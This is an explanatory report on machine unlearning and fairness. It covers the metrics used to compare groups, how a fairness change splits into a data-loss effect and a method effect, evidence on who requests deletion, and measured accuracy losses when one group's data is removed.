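# Fairness side effects of removing data from trained models

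## What is machine unlearning, and how is fairness between groups measured?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. It grew out of privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Many researchers interpret that right as also covering models trained on the data.

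Removing data can also change how well a model works for different groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older patients. These changes are the fairness side effects of unlearning. A lender's model that has lost many records from one ethnic group may get worse at judging applicants from that group, and the removal procedure may add errors of its own. A single before-and-after comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

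### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay. The loan records are in a database, with one row per customer. The model is a separate file of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and goes through the records in small batches. After each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. By the end, every parameter reflects many customers rather than any particular one. If the bank then deletes a customer's row from the database, the parameters don't change.

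*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why it is hard to subtract the customer's contribution. Each update builds on all the earlier ones, so a record from the first batch indirectly affects every later step. The batches also come in random order, and two training runs on identical data produce different models, so a difference in parameters doesn't prove that the data differed. The researchers also knew of no efficient way to measure how a single record had affected the parameters of a large neural network.

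Logging the updates only partly helps. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe AmnesiacML, which stores the parameter change from every batch and later subtracts the changes from batches that held deleted records. They note that it does not ensure complete forgetting. The remaining updates came from a model that the deleted records had already shifted.

### The models and the two kinds of unlearning

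A deletion request divides the training data into a forget set (the examples to remove) and a retained set (the examples that stay). The original model is trained on all the data before any deletion. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retained set alone. The unlearned model is whatever an unlearning method produces in response to the request.

Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model so that the forget set has no influence on the result. For example, SISA (Bourtoule and colleagues) trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the affected ones. Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model's parameters until it resembles a retrained model. This takes much less computation but gives weaker guarantees. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) avoid the word "exact" because readers may conclude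 that such methods can perfectly remove anything, when they remove only the influence of specified training examples.

Because training is random, a training procedure yields a whole distribution of possible models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning in terms of distributions: training on a record and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of models as never training on it at all. Approximate methods with mathematical guarantees relax this. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, use a standard version. Write $D$ for the training data, $R$ for the forget set (a single record in the basic definition), $A$ for the training procedure and $M$ for the unlearning method. Then for every set of models $S$,

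$$\Pr[M(A(D), D, R) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus R) \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. The larger they are, the more an observer could learn by asking whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. Proofs of this kind usually need a convex loss function, meaning an error surface without separate valleys, and deep neural networks do not have one. Many of the approximate methods that do work on deep networks come with no formal guarantee of removal.

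### Four measures of fairness

None of these definitions involves groups, so fairness needs separate measures. The measures here are of group fairness, which compares a model's average behaviour across groups that the analyst defines in advance. Individual fairness instead requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Below, $y = 1$ means that a person is in fact qualified, $\hat{y} = 1$ means that the model approves them, and $A$ and $B$ are two groups.

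Group accuracy is the share of test examples from one group that the model gets right:

$$\text{Acc}_g = \Pr[\hat{y} = y \mid g].$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, that is, how often the model approves their members:

$$\text{DP} = \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid A] - \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid B].$$

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates, with the less favoured group on top:

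$$\text{DI} = \frac{\Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid B]}{\Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid A]}.$$

The equalized odds gap takes account of who is qualified. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it approves. The gap averages the differences between the groups in both:

$$\text{EO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B| + |\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B|\big).$$

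Some studies report only the difference in true positive rates, called the equal opportunity difference. A perfectly even model scores 1 on the disparate impact ratio and 0 on each of the gaps.

Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of them qualified. In group A, the model approves 45 qualified people and 5 unqualified ones. In group B, it approves 35 qualified people and 5 unqualified ones. The first column of figures in the table gives the results for this model, and the second gives the results for a variant that makes the same decisions for group A but approves ten more unqualified people in group B.

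| Measure | First model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.30 |
| Group accuracy, A and B | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.10 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.10 | 0.20 |

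For the first model, the demographic parity gap, the equalized odds gap and the difference in accuracy all happen to be 0.10, and that agreement is misleading. The model treats unqualified people in the two groups alike, but it rejects qualified people in group B three times as often as qualified people in group A (15 in 50 against 5 in 50). The equalized odds gap is only 0.10 because it averages this difference of 0.20 with the zero difference for unqualified people.

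The variant is perfectly fair by demographic parity and by the disparate impact ratio. Yet its equalized odds gap has doubled, its accuracy for group B has fallen by ten points, and the qualified people in group B are no better off. If a deletion turned the first model into the variant, a study of selection rates would find that fairness improved, while a study of errors would find that it worsened. Both findings would be correct, so a claim that unlearning "hurts fairness" or "leaves fairness intact" means little unless it specifies the measure.

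The first model's ratio of 0.80 is exactly at the threshold in US federal guidelines on hiring. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. One fewer approval in group B would lower the ratio to 0.78. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) adapted this threshold for machine learning, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still uses 0.80 as the pass mark for hiring software.

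*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) warns against equating the rule's threshold with the legal concept. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing business necessity, and the guidelines allow for further evidence where the numbers are too small to be reliable. This allowance matters for deletion, which often concerns small groups. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the rule's main sponsor and the agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, plans to rescind its guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review quotes the commission as saying that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

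### Splitting the change in two

Whichever measure $m$ an analyst chooses, the change from the original model to the unlearned model is the sum of two parts:

$$m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}} = (m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{original}}) + (m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{retrained}}).$$

The first bracket is the data-loss effect, the change caused by training without the forget set. The second is the method effect, the further change caused by using an unlearning method instead of full retraining. The equation is true by arithmetic, since the retrained model's score cancels out, but it is useful for assigning responsibility. People who rely on the model experience the total of the two effects. An engineer choosing between unlearning methods can influence the method effect, but if the training procedure is fixed, a method can remove the data-loss effect only by failing to imitate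 retraining.

The data-loss effect and the method effect can have opposite signs. Suppose the original model classifies 80% of group B correctly. Many members of the group then withdraw their records, and a model retrained without those records classifies 74% correctly. A quick approximate method instead produces an unlearned model that classifies 79% correctly. The total change of minus one point looks harmless because a method effect of plus five points offsets most of the data-loss effect of minus six.

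That plus five for group B may mean that the method found a better solution than retraining did, or that group B kept its accuracy because the method failed to remove much of the deleted data's influence.

Real results show the same pattern. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, then removed half of the training images of blond men, who made up less than 1% of the data. The original model correctly classified 40.6% of the blond men in the test set, the retrained model 34.4%, and SCRUB, an approximate method, 35.9%. The data-loss effect was therefore minus 6.2 points and the method effect plus 1.5. De Min and colleagues define groups by true label as well as sex, so "group accuracy" for blond men is the true positive rate among men. These figures are averages over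 three runs, which is few for judging a 1.5-point difference in so small a group.

In another experiment, De Min and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from FairFace, a set of face photographs, and then removed half of the images of Black people aged 20 to 29. Accuracy for that group was 71.2% in the original model and 58.7% in a model retrained without those images. An approximate method called L1-sparse kept it at 69.4%, a method effect of plus 10.7 points that offset most of the 12.5-point loss from retraining. But the L1-sparse model was also right about 74.1% of the forget set, the images it was supposed to have unlearned, compared with 57.8% for the retrained model. De Min and colleagues interpret such a gap as a sign of partial removal. A small total change in fairness is therefore not reassuring until a check like this has shown that the data are gone.

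*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) shows a similar split for estimation error, the distance between an unlearned model's parameters and the ones they are meant to estimate. This error divides into an "oracle" term and an unlearning cost, which depends partly on the proportion of the data removed. The result does not involve groups, so it supports the fairness version only by analogy.

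Each of the three scores in the split needs to be averaged over several runs, because every training run produces a different model. The gap between groups is better reported as a signed difference, because an absolute value doesn't show which group is ahead. If group A leads by five points before a deletion and group B leads by five points afterwards, the absolute gap is unchanged, even though the disadvantage has moved from group B to group A.

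### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers judge unlearning against a model retrained without the deleted data because a person who withdraws a record wants the model to be as it would have been without that record. Retraining achieves this by construction. Bourtoule and colleagues describe it as a certificate to the data's owner that the data are gone, and many papers call it the gold standard.

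Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the removed data tests whether the removal worked, but it doesn't measure fairness. Suppose the original model approves 90% of qualified people in group A and 70% in group B. If a few randomly chosen people withdraw, retraining will most likely reproduce the gap, and a perfect unlearning method will then reproduce it too. If the people who withdraw come mostly from group B, the retrained model may serve group B worse than before, and a perfect method will copy that as well. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that accuracy can fall even under full retraining, when too many examples are removed or when the removed examples are especially typical of their kind.

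De Min and colleagues follow the usual practice of scoring each method by how far it differs from a reference model on every measure, whether higher or lower. If the reference were an ordinary retrained model, a method that left group B with higher accuracy than retraining would score worse for it. De Min and colleagues argue that unlearning should also preserve the accuracy each group had under the original model, and they use as their reference a model retrained with extra weight on the depleted groups. A method can closely match an ordinary retrained model and still fail to protect each group's accuracy.

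Retraining has limits even as a standard for removal. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tests data in which examples very similar to the deleted ones remain, and finds that the deleted examples' influence can survive even retraining from scratch. Bogen and colleagues give an example in which a person's records are removed from the training data, but the records of many similar people remain. When given that person's address and demographic details, the retrained model infers the person's health.

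### Removing data and removing a concept

"Unlearning" also refers to removing a capability from a model, such as an image generator's ability to produce nudity or a language model's ability to explain how to make a toxin. No list of training records corresponds to such a capability.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, the data explicitly presented to the model in training, from the latent information and higher-order concepts that the model forms by generalising. Retraining can remove observed information, but it cannot guarantee the removal of a concept. Even if every mention of a telephone number is removed from the training data, a model that has learned what telephone numbers look like may still produce it. Most methods aimed at concepts therefore work on outputs, either by training the model further to steer it away from the unwanted material or by adding a filter.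 The training data's influence can remain in the parameters, so a filter that blocks nude images is not the same as deleting the photographs of a person who has asked for erasure.

This difference determines whether the two effects can be separated. When people withdraw their records, the forget set is a definite list, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model without those records. For nudity, someone first has to decide what belongs on the list, which might include only pornography, or also medical images, classical paintings and beach photographs. Each choice gives a different retrained model and so a different data-loss effect. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about Spiderman, where a developer would have to decide whether to delete pictures of people in Halloween costumes.

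Fairness research does not always distinguish removing training data from making a model "forget" a group. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna (2026) makes CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, "forget" the group of young women by altering its text prompts or internal representations. In one example, the altered model labels a young woman's face as an old woman's. This error affects one group and deserves attention, but Haruna removed no photographs from CLIP's training data, so the experiment cannot show how the loss of data would affect young women if many of them asked for their pictures to be deleted.

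## Do some groups ask for deletion more than others?

Research on fairness in unlearning often assumes that some groups file more deletion requests than others. When requests are concentrated, meaning that some groups make more of them than their share of the data would predict, the data-loss effect can fall mainly on those groups. Some papers treat this imbalance as established and say the likely requesters are wealthy, well-educated people. The sources they cite give that claim little support, and the largest public counts of real requests include almost no information about the requesters' income, education, sex or ethnicity.

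### The claim about wealth and education

De Min and colleagues incorrectly credit Zhang and colleagues with finding that wealthier, highly educated people are more likely to request unlearning. Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public datasets (about incomes, a bank's customers and criminal defendants) and chose which records to delete themselves. In some tests they removed between 1% and 20% of the records at random. In others they removed half the records of a single group, either a privileged one, such as men, or an unprivileged one. They say they tested both kinds of group because the datasets lacked the personal details that would identify likely requesters. The income dataset does record education and whether each person earns more than $50,000, but it can't show who would have asked for deletion.

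The claim appears in their paper only as background, with one citation for wealth and another for education. They write that rich families value privacy for their safety and so tend to send more requests. For this, they cite a 2001 article by Upton, Teal and Felan about strategic and business planning in fast-growing family firms. It came out 13 years before the European Union's top court established a right to have search results removed.

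The citation for education, a public opinion survey, is more relevant. The European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019) found that 67% of respondents had heard of the General Data Protection Regulation. In its announcement of the results, the European Commission (2019) reported that 57% of about 27,000 Europeans had heard of the right to have their data deleted. These figures measure awareness, but respondents could also answer that they had used the right, so the survey might show whether graduates use it more often. However, Zhang and colleagues give no figure from the survey, and any such pattern would concern requests to all kinds of organisations. Few of those requests would have involved a trained model.

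*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), a later paper by Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, supports the premise with different citations. They test unlearning on models that answer questions about pictures of invented people. They argue that people value privacy differently depending on their economic status, residence and education, and conclude that real requests are "inherently unbalanced" towards particular groups. For economic status, they cite Epstein and Quinn's *Markers of Online Privacy Marginalization* (2020), which examines social and economic differences in privacy attitudes, literacy and behaviour on social media. However, protecting oneself on a social network is different from asking a company to erase a record. For residence, they cite a 2006 study of the value people put on keeping their location private. For education, they cite a 2021 article about whether university students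 care about data privacy, but a study of students alone can't show how they differ from people who never went to university.

Orsingher and colleagues also cite De Min and colleagues for the claim that some groups request deletion more than others. Three of the five people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote the earlier one. De Min and colleagues relied on Zhang and colleagues, who relied on the article about family firms. Each citation made the claim look better supported, but none of these sources had counted deletion requests by wealth or education.

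The claim may still be true, because filing a request takes time, knowledge and some confidence with official forms, and well-educated people often have more of all three. But people's stated views on privacy don't reliably predict what they do, so a survey of attitudes can't replace a count of requests.

### Who asked Google to remove search results

The most detailed count comes from Google. After the court's ruling in May 2014, Europeans could ask search engines to remove links from the results for their own name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein et al., 2019) analysed every such request to Google up to the end of May 2019. It counted 502,648 requesters, who asked Google to remove about 3.2 million links. The countries covered have roughly 525 million inhabitants, so about one person in a thousand filed a request in five years.

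Google's reviewers began labelling requesters by type in January 2016. The table shows each type's share of the links and how often Google agreed to remove them.

| Requester | Share of links | Share of those links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor (under 18) | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politician or government official | 3.5% | 13.2% |
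| Company | 2.2% | 0% |
| Deceased person, through a representative | 0.4% | 24.3% |

These labels cover public roles and leave out sex, income, education and ethnicity, because reviewers chose them to help weigh privacy against the public interest. The label for minors is the only evidence on age. People under 18 are nearly a fifth of the EU's population but account for 5.6% of the links. This may only mean that there has been less time for unwelcome search results about them to build up.

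Bertram and colleagues have much better evidence on differences between countries. For every thousand internet users, people in France asked for the removal of 12 links, and people in Germany and the United Kingdom about 7. Rates across all the countries ranged from about 3 to 20. News sites accounted for 33.0% of the links people in Italy asked to have removed and 26.2% in the United Kingdom, compared with 12.1% in France and 10.5% in Germany. Bertram and colleagues connect this to how newspapers report crime, since Italian and British papers name people more often than French and German ones, which tend to leave names out. National differences in requests may therefore reflect what publishers print as much as how people feel about privacy.

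Wealth may also affect who requests deletion and who obtains it. The thousand most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, filed 16.3% of the requests and obtained 23.4% of the removals. Most were law firms and reputation management agencies, along with some people who had a large online presence. Given the overall removal rate of 44.5%, these shares imply that Google granted about 64% of this group's requests and about 41% of everyone else's. Professional help costs money, so wealthier people may be over-represented among the clients, but the study has no data on who the clients were. The firms may also have succeeded more often because they chose stronger cases or made fewer mistakes.

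#### What the 44.4% measures

De Min and colleagues cite one figure from this study as evidence that some social groups ask to be forgotten more often than others. They write that 44.4% of "unlearning requests to news websites" relate to crimes or professional wrongdoing. The figure is the sum of two entries in a table of page content. Of the requested links to news sites, 22.3% concerned crime and 22.1% professional wrongdoing.

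People sent these requests to Google, not to the news sites, and none of them asked for unlearning. When Google removes a link, no model has to be retrained, and the article stays online and can still turn up in searches that don't include the person's name. The percentage applies only to news pages, which made up 18.5% of the requested links, so crime and wrongdoing on news sites account for about 8% of the total. The label "crime" includes acquittals and exonerations as well as convictions.

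The figure describes the pages, not the people who filed the requests. Bertram and colleagues report nothing about the requesters' sex. Men may file more of these requests, because courts convict more men than women, but that guess would need checking before anyone built an experiment on it.

### Requests to delete data

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) is a closer match to the deletion of training data. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened it in January 2026. A resident files one request, which goes to every registered data broker. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. According to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), more than 300,000 people signed up in the first five months. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026), in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, put the total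 at more than 345,000 requests by 15 July, equal to roughly 0.9% of California's population of about 39 million.

Most of these people signed up early. White reported 18,000 requests in the first 48 hours and more than 242,000 by 27 February (*CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*). Requests averaged about 4,200 a day over the first two months, then about 750 a day until mid-July. At the slower pace, the total would take nearly six more years to reach 5% of the population.

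The agency's figures don't break requests down by age, sex, income, ethnicity or county. Rosemblat and Andrusov report that a third of requests include at least one technical identifier, such as a phone's advertising ID, a vehicle identification number or the ID of an internet-connected television. Finding an advertising ID takes some technical confidence, so people who submit one may not be typical Californians, but this is weak evidence about any demographic group.

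A request also may not lead to a deletion. Brokers started processing the requests on 1 August 2026. Every 45 days, they download lists of scrambled identifiers, scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. A broker that holds a person's record under an old address or telephone number may find no match. CalPrivacy plans to review the outcomes of the first 90 days, which should show how many requests led to deletions. Whether a broker must also remove the data from models it has already trained is a separate legal question.

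Before DROP, people had to contact each broker separately, and many brokers received almost no requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, close to 150 of about 570 registered firms reported receiving no deletion requests from Californians.

Surveys give much higher rates. In March 2019, 13% of Finns said they had used the European right to deletion, and another 44% had heard of it but not used it, according to Statista's *Have you heard of the right to have their data deleted*. In Sweden, 10% had used it and 57% had only heard of it, according to Statista's *Share of individuals who heard of the right to have their data*. Swedes were more likely than Finns to know of the right but less likely to have used it. About 15% of the Swedes who knew of it had used it, compared with about 23% of the Finns. If both samples were close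 to the survey's average of about 960 people per country, the 13% and 10% figures each have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

These rates are more than ten times California's, but they count anyone who has ever used the right, including a Finn who asked only one shop to delete an old account. People may also misremember unsubscribing from a mailing list as a deletion request. The rate for any single organisation must therefore be far below 13%.

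England's national data opt-out lets patients keep their confidential health records from being used for research and planning, and roughly one patient in twenty has opted out. The health service publishes the counts by age, sex and area, so they are a more promising source on demographic differences than the totals from Google or DROP. However, an opt-out restricts only later uses of a record and does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

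### Barriers to filing a request

If some groups file fewer deletion requests, it may be because asking is harder for them. People must first know that they can ask, and the Eurobarometer survey implies that 43% of Europeans had not heard of the right to deletion in 2019.

People who do know may still have trouble finding the form. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, reports that reporters found 35 data brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's search results. DROP removes the need to find these pages, but users still have to prove that they live in California. Rosemblat and Andrusov report that 19% of the feedback on the platform concerned this verification, and another 13% asked for more information about advertising IDs and other identifiers. These figures cover only people who reached the platform and wrote to the agency, so they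 leave out anyone who gave up without writing.

Many requests also fail because the requester makes a mistake. Bertram and colleagues found that Google had rejected 25.8% of requests since 2016 for errors like giving the address of Facebook's home page instead of a particular profile. People who are used to official forms, or can pay someone to fill them in, probably have fewer requests rejected this way.

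Poorer people don't necessarily care less about privacy. *How Technology Experiences and Resources Vary by Socioeconomic Status, Race, and Ethnicity*, from Data & Society, describes Mary Madden's study of privacy among poorer Americans. Most people in households with incomes below $20,000 a year were acutely aware of various digital privacy harms, but many said it would be hard to get the tools to protect themselves. This fits the idea that wealthier people file more deletion requests, though the study did not count requests either.

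People with the most to fear from a database have the strongest motive to leave it, so requests could instead be concentrated among people with less power. Data & Society mentions a US government plan to collect immigrants' social media information and search history, and a plan like that could prompt immigrants to withdraw data that others leave in place. Easier procedures could also change who files, since money and education should matter less when a request is free and takes ten minutes than they did when a person had to write to hundreds of brokers.

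### Coordinated withdrawal

Individuals who decide separately will rarely remove much of any group's data, but a campaign could do so more easily. In a "data strike", the users of a service withhold or delete their data together to pressure the company that runs it. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes against recommender systems in *Data Strikes* (2019) and concluded that the strikes could be effective.

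A data strike puts pressure on a company by deliberately making its model worse, which can be unfair when the strikers belong mostly to one group. If a tenth of a film service's older customers delete their viewing histories in protest, recommendations may get worse for the other older customers, who never joined the strike. The company may still feel little pressure if older customers are a small part of its business.

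Real requests already come in waves. In the first two months after the European ruling took effect, people asked Google to remove about 282,000 links, and from 2015 onwards the average was about 47,000 a month. In England, health opt-outs rose sharply in mid-2021, when campaigners opposed a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. Publicity also reaches particular audiences. One DROP user told CalPrivacy they had heard about the platform on KDFC, a public radio station. A message that spread through one church network, trade union or language community could concentrate requests in that group, and statewide totals would not show it.

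### How concentrated would requests have to be?

Even without demographic data, simple arithmetic can show how uneven requests would need to be for a group to lose a large part of its records. Let $r$ be the share of all records that people delete, $p$ the group's share of the data and $q$ its share of the deletion requests. If each person has one record, then

$$\text{share of the group's records lost} = \frac{q}{p} \times r.$$

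The ratio $q/p$ measures concentration by comparing a group's share of deletion requests, $q$, with its share of the data, $p$. It is 1 when the two shares are equal and 5 when the group's share of requests is five times its share of the data. Its maximum is $1/p$, reached when every request comes from that group. If a fraction $r$ of all records is deleted, a group can therefore lose half its records only if it makes up no more than $2r$ of the data.

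If a broker has records on a million Californians and 0.9% of them ask for deletion, it receives 9,000 requests. A group of 50,000 people, or 5% of the data, would file 450 of these if everyone asked at the same rate, and would lose 0.9% of its records. To lose 10%, the group would have to file 5,000 requests, or 56% of the total. Its members would have to ask at 11 times the average rate and about 24 times the rate of everyone else. The group could not lose 50% of its records, because that would take 25,000 requests and there are only 9,000.

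The table applies the same calculation to the rates above.

| Basis for the rate | Share of people who ask | Concentration for a 10% loss | Concentration for a 50% loss | Largest group that could lose 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google removals, 2014 to 2019 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 0.2% of the data |
| DROP, January to mid-July 2026 | 0.9% | 11 | 56 | 1.8% of the data |
| Swedes who say they have used the right | 10% | 1 | 5 | 20% of the data |
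| Finns who say they have used the right | 13% | below 1 | 4 | 26% of the data |

The rows for Sweden and Finland are upper limits because they are calculated as if every request had gone to the same organisation. DROP is the best guide to a single company's data, because each request goes to all the registered brokers. At England's average opt-out rate of about 5%, a group would lose 10% of its data if its members opted out at twice that rate, which is quite conceivable. To lose half, they would have to opt out at ten times the average rate.

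The largest measured difference between groups is between countries in requests to Google. The most active country asked for about seven times as many removals per internet user as the least active, and France asked for about 1.7 times as many as Germany. These ratios count links, and a few busy law firms can inflate them. The most active country's ratio to the overall average is also smaller than seven, because the factor of seven compares it with the least active country. These ratios are all below the 11 times the average that a 10% loss would require at California's rate.

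Experiments usually delete a much larger share of the data than this. When Zhang and colleagues delete half of a group that makes up half the data, they remove a quarter of all records, about 28 times the share of Californians who have used DROP. They took their range of 1% to 20% for random deletion from Bertram and colleagues, who studied requests to hide search results and gave no figure for the share of a training dataset that people ask to delete. Of the four levels Zhang and colleagues tested, only 1% is close to California's rate.

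Another reason De Min and colleagues' experiment with photographs of blond men is unrealistic is that every deletion request comes from this one tiny group. Blond men appear in about 0.8% of the training images, so their concentration is 125. Deleting half of their pictures removes only 0.4% of the data, which is lower than California's request rate. Orsingher and colleagues go further by testing cases in which 10%, 50% or 90% of one group withdraws and nobody else does. They also test a milder case in which one group makes 75% of the requests and the rest are spread evenly. If that group made up a tenth of the data, its concentration would be nearly 8.

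Extreme tests can still be useful because they make an effect large enough to measure and show what a successful campaign might do. But their results can't be used to predict how ordinary requests will affect a model.

The formula also assumes one record per person, but some people have many more. Among Google's requesters, 35% asked for the removal of a single link, while the most active one asked for 8,222. A dataset of photographs or medical visits could be just as uneven, so withdrawals by a few members of a group might remove a large part of its data.

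In very small groups, chance alone can cause a large loss. Suppose a hospital's dataset includes 20 patients with a particular combination of age, ethnicity and illness, and each has a 0.9% chance of asking for deletion. Two requests would remove 10% of the group. The probability of at least two is about 1.4%, so a dataset with a hundred groups of this size would probably contain at least one that had lost a tenth or more of its records, even if patients in every group were equally likely to ask for deletion.

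## Does retraining without the deleted data hurt the group that left?

Retraining often hurts the group that left, although some groups lose no accuracy. In several experiments, a model retrained without half of one group's examples became 6 to 13 points less accurate for that group, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. This is the data-loss effect, which appears even when the removal is perfect. It happens both because the group counts for less in training and because the model has fewer examples of the group to learn from.

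### The group counts for less

Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average error over all the examples, so a group's weight in that average equals its share of the data. Suppose a dataset has $N$ examples and a group's share is $p$. If a fraction $r$ of the group leaves, $pN(1-r)$ of its examples remain out of a total of $N(1-pr)$. The group's new share is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

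A group that starts with 10% of the data and loses half its members ends up with 5.3%.

To see what this does to errors, imagine a model that has to use a single number for everyone. The best number is 0 for the large group, which has 90% of the data, and 1 for the small group, which has 10%. If $w$ is the small group's share, training picks the number $\theta$ that minimises the average squared error,

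$$(1-w)\,\theta^2 + w\,(1-\theta)^2.$$

The minimum is at $\theta = w$, so training gives $\theta = 0.10$. The small group's squared error is then $(1-0.10)^2 = 0.81$ and the large group's is 0.01. After half the small group leaves, retraining gives $\theta = 0.053$, which raises the small group's error to about 0.90 and lowers the large group's to about 0.003.

The whole population is still 90% large group and 10% small group, and its average error rises only from 0.090 to 0.092, so the average barely shows the harm to the small group. Measuring error on the retained data is even more misleading. That error falls from 0.09 to 0.05 because the people the model serves worst now make up less of the test. A fair comparison therefore needs a test set with the same mix of people before and after the deletion.

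If half of the large group leaves instead, its share falls from 90% to 82% and its error rises only from 0.01 to 0.03. The small group's error falls from 0.81 to 0.67. Large groups can lose many members with little increase in error because the model still fits mainly them.

### The model has fewer examples of the group

The first mechanism depends on the model having to compromise between groups. A model that can treat each group separately doesn't have to compromise, but it still needs examples from each group to learn what is particular to it.

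Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work through a simple case. Suppose a model predicts pay from experience and similar features. Each feature has the same effect in both groups, but the groups start from different base levels. Examples from everyone help the model learn the shared effects, while only a group's own examples reveal its base level. If $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group, $n$ the total, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the unavoidable noise in pay, the group's expected squared error is

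$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right).$$

The last term, the error in the shared effects, shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Halving a group of 1,000 raises the middle term from 0.001 to 0.002, a negligible change, but halving a group of 10 raises it from 0.1 to 0.2.

For real models, Rolf and colleagues propose a more general formula, with constants to be estimated for each group:

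$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-a} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-b} + \delta_g.$$

The first term depends on the number of examples from the group, the second depends on the number from all groups, and the third is error that more data can't remove. When they fitted this to a classifier that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they travel by air or land, the second term was close to zero. Their estimates imply that halving the number of animal pictures would raise the error on animals by almost 40%. For skin images of patients aged 55 and over, the same calculation gives an increase of about 15%. They warn against taking the constants too literally, because quite different values can fit the same data.

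A model that receives each person's group as an input can fit the groups separately. It then compromises less between them, but it has to learn the separate parts from few examples. Rolf and colleagues found that a very small group's results can worsen more sharply when the model has this information.

Deletion can hurt a group by shrinking its share of the data or by leaving the model fewer of its records to learn from. Random deletion keeps every group's share roughly the same, so it mostly removes the first problem but not the second. In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) delete 1%, 5% or 10% of patients at random from hospital datasets. One dataset, used to predict shock in intensive care, has 48,288 stays, including 262 for Native American patients. About 210 of those 262 would be in the training set.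 Deleting 10% at random would remove about 21 of them, leaving the model about 190 from which to learn any patterns particular to that group.

### Image classifiers that lost half of one group

De Min and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of what happens when one group leaves, including the CelebA and FairFace results given earlier. They took a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier pretrained on a large, general image collection, and trained it further on three datasets, CelebA, FairFace and Waterbirds. They then repeated the training without a random half of one group's images.

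Waterbirds contains pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, so its "groups" are combinations of a bird and a background. It is a standard test of whether a model relies on misleading cues, but its results apply to people only by analogy. The same is true of a fourth test, on MultiNLI, in which a model classifies how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first. Each cell below gives the original model's result, then the retrained model's, in percentage points.

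| Group that lost half its examples | Group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 40.6 to 34.4 | 95.9 to 95.9 | 24.2 to 27.0 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 56.6 to 49.4 | 87.7 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.4 |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 (FairFace) | 71.2 to 58.7 | 57.2 to 56.5 | 5.4 to 9.2 |
| One group of sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 59.3 to 50.8 | 82.3 to 82.3 | 14.4 to 19.3 |

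The FairFace result is the most convincing because the loss of 12.5 points is several times the variation between runs. The Waterbirds result is the weakest. The dataset's smallest group has only 56 training images, and the original model's accuracy for the depleted group had a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, nearly as much as the 7.2-point loss.

In CelebA, the demographic parity gap rose only from 18.7 to 18.9 points, so it would not have shown most of the harm. Blond men are about 2% of the men in the dataset, so a model can misclassify many more of them with little change in the share of men it labels "blond".

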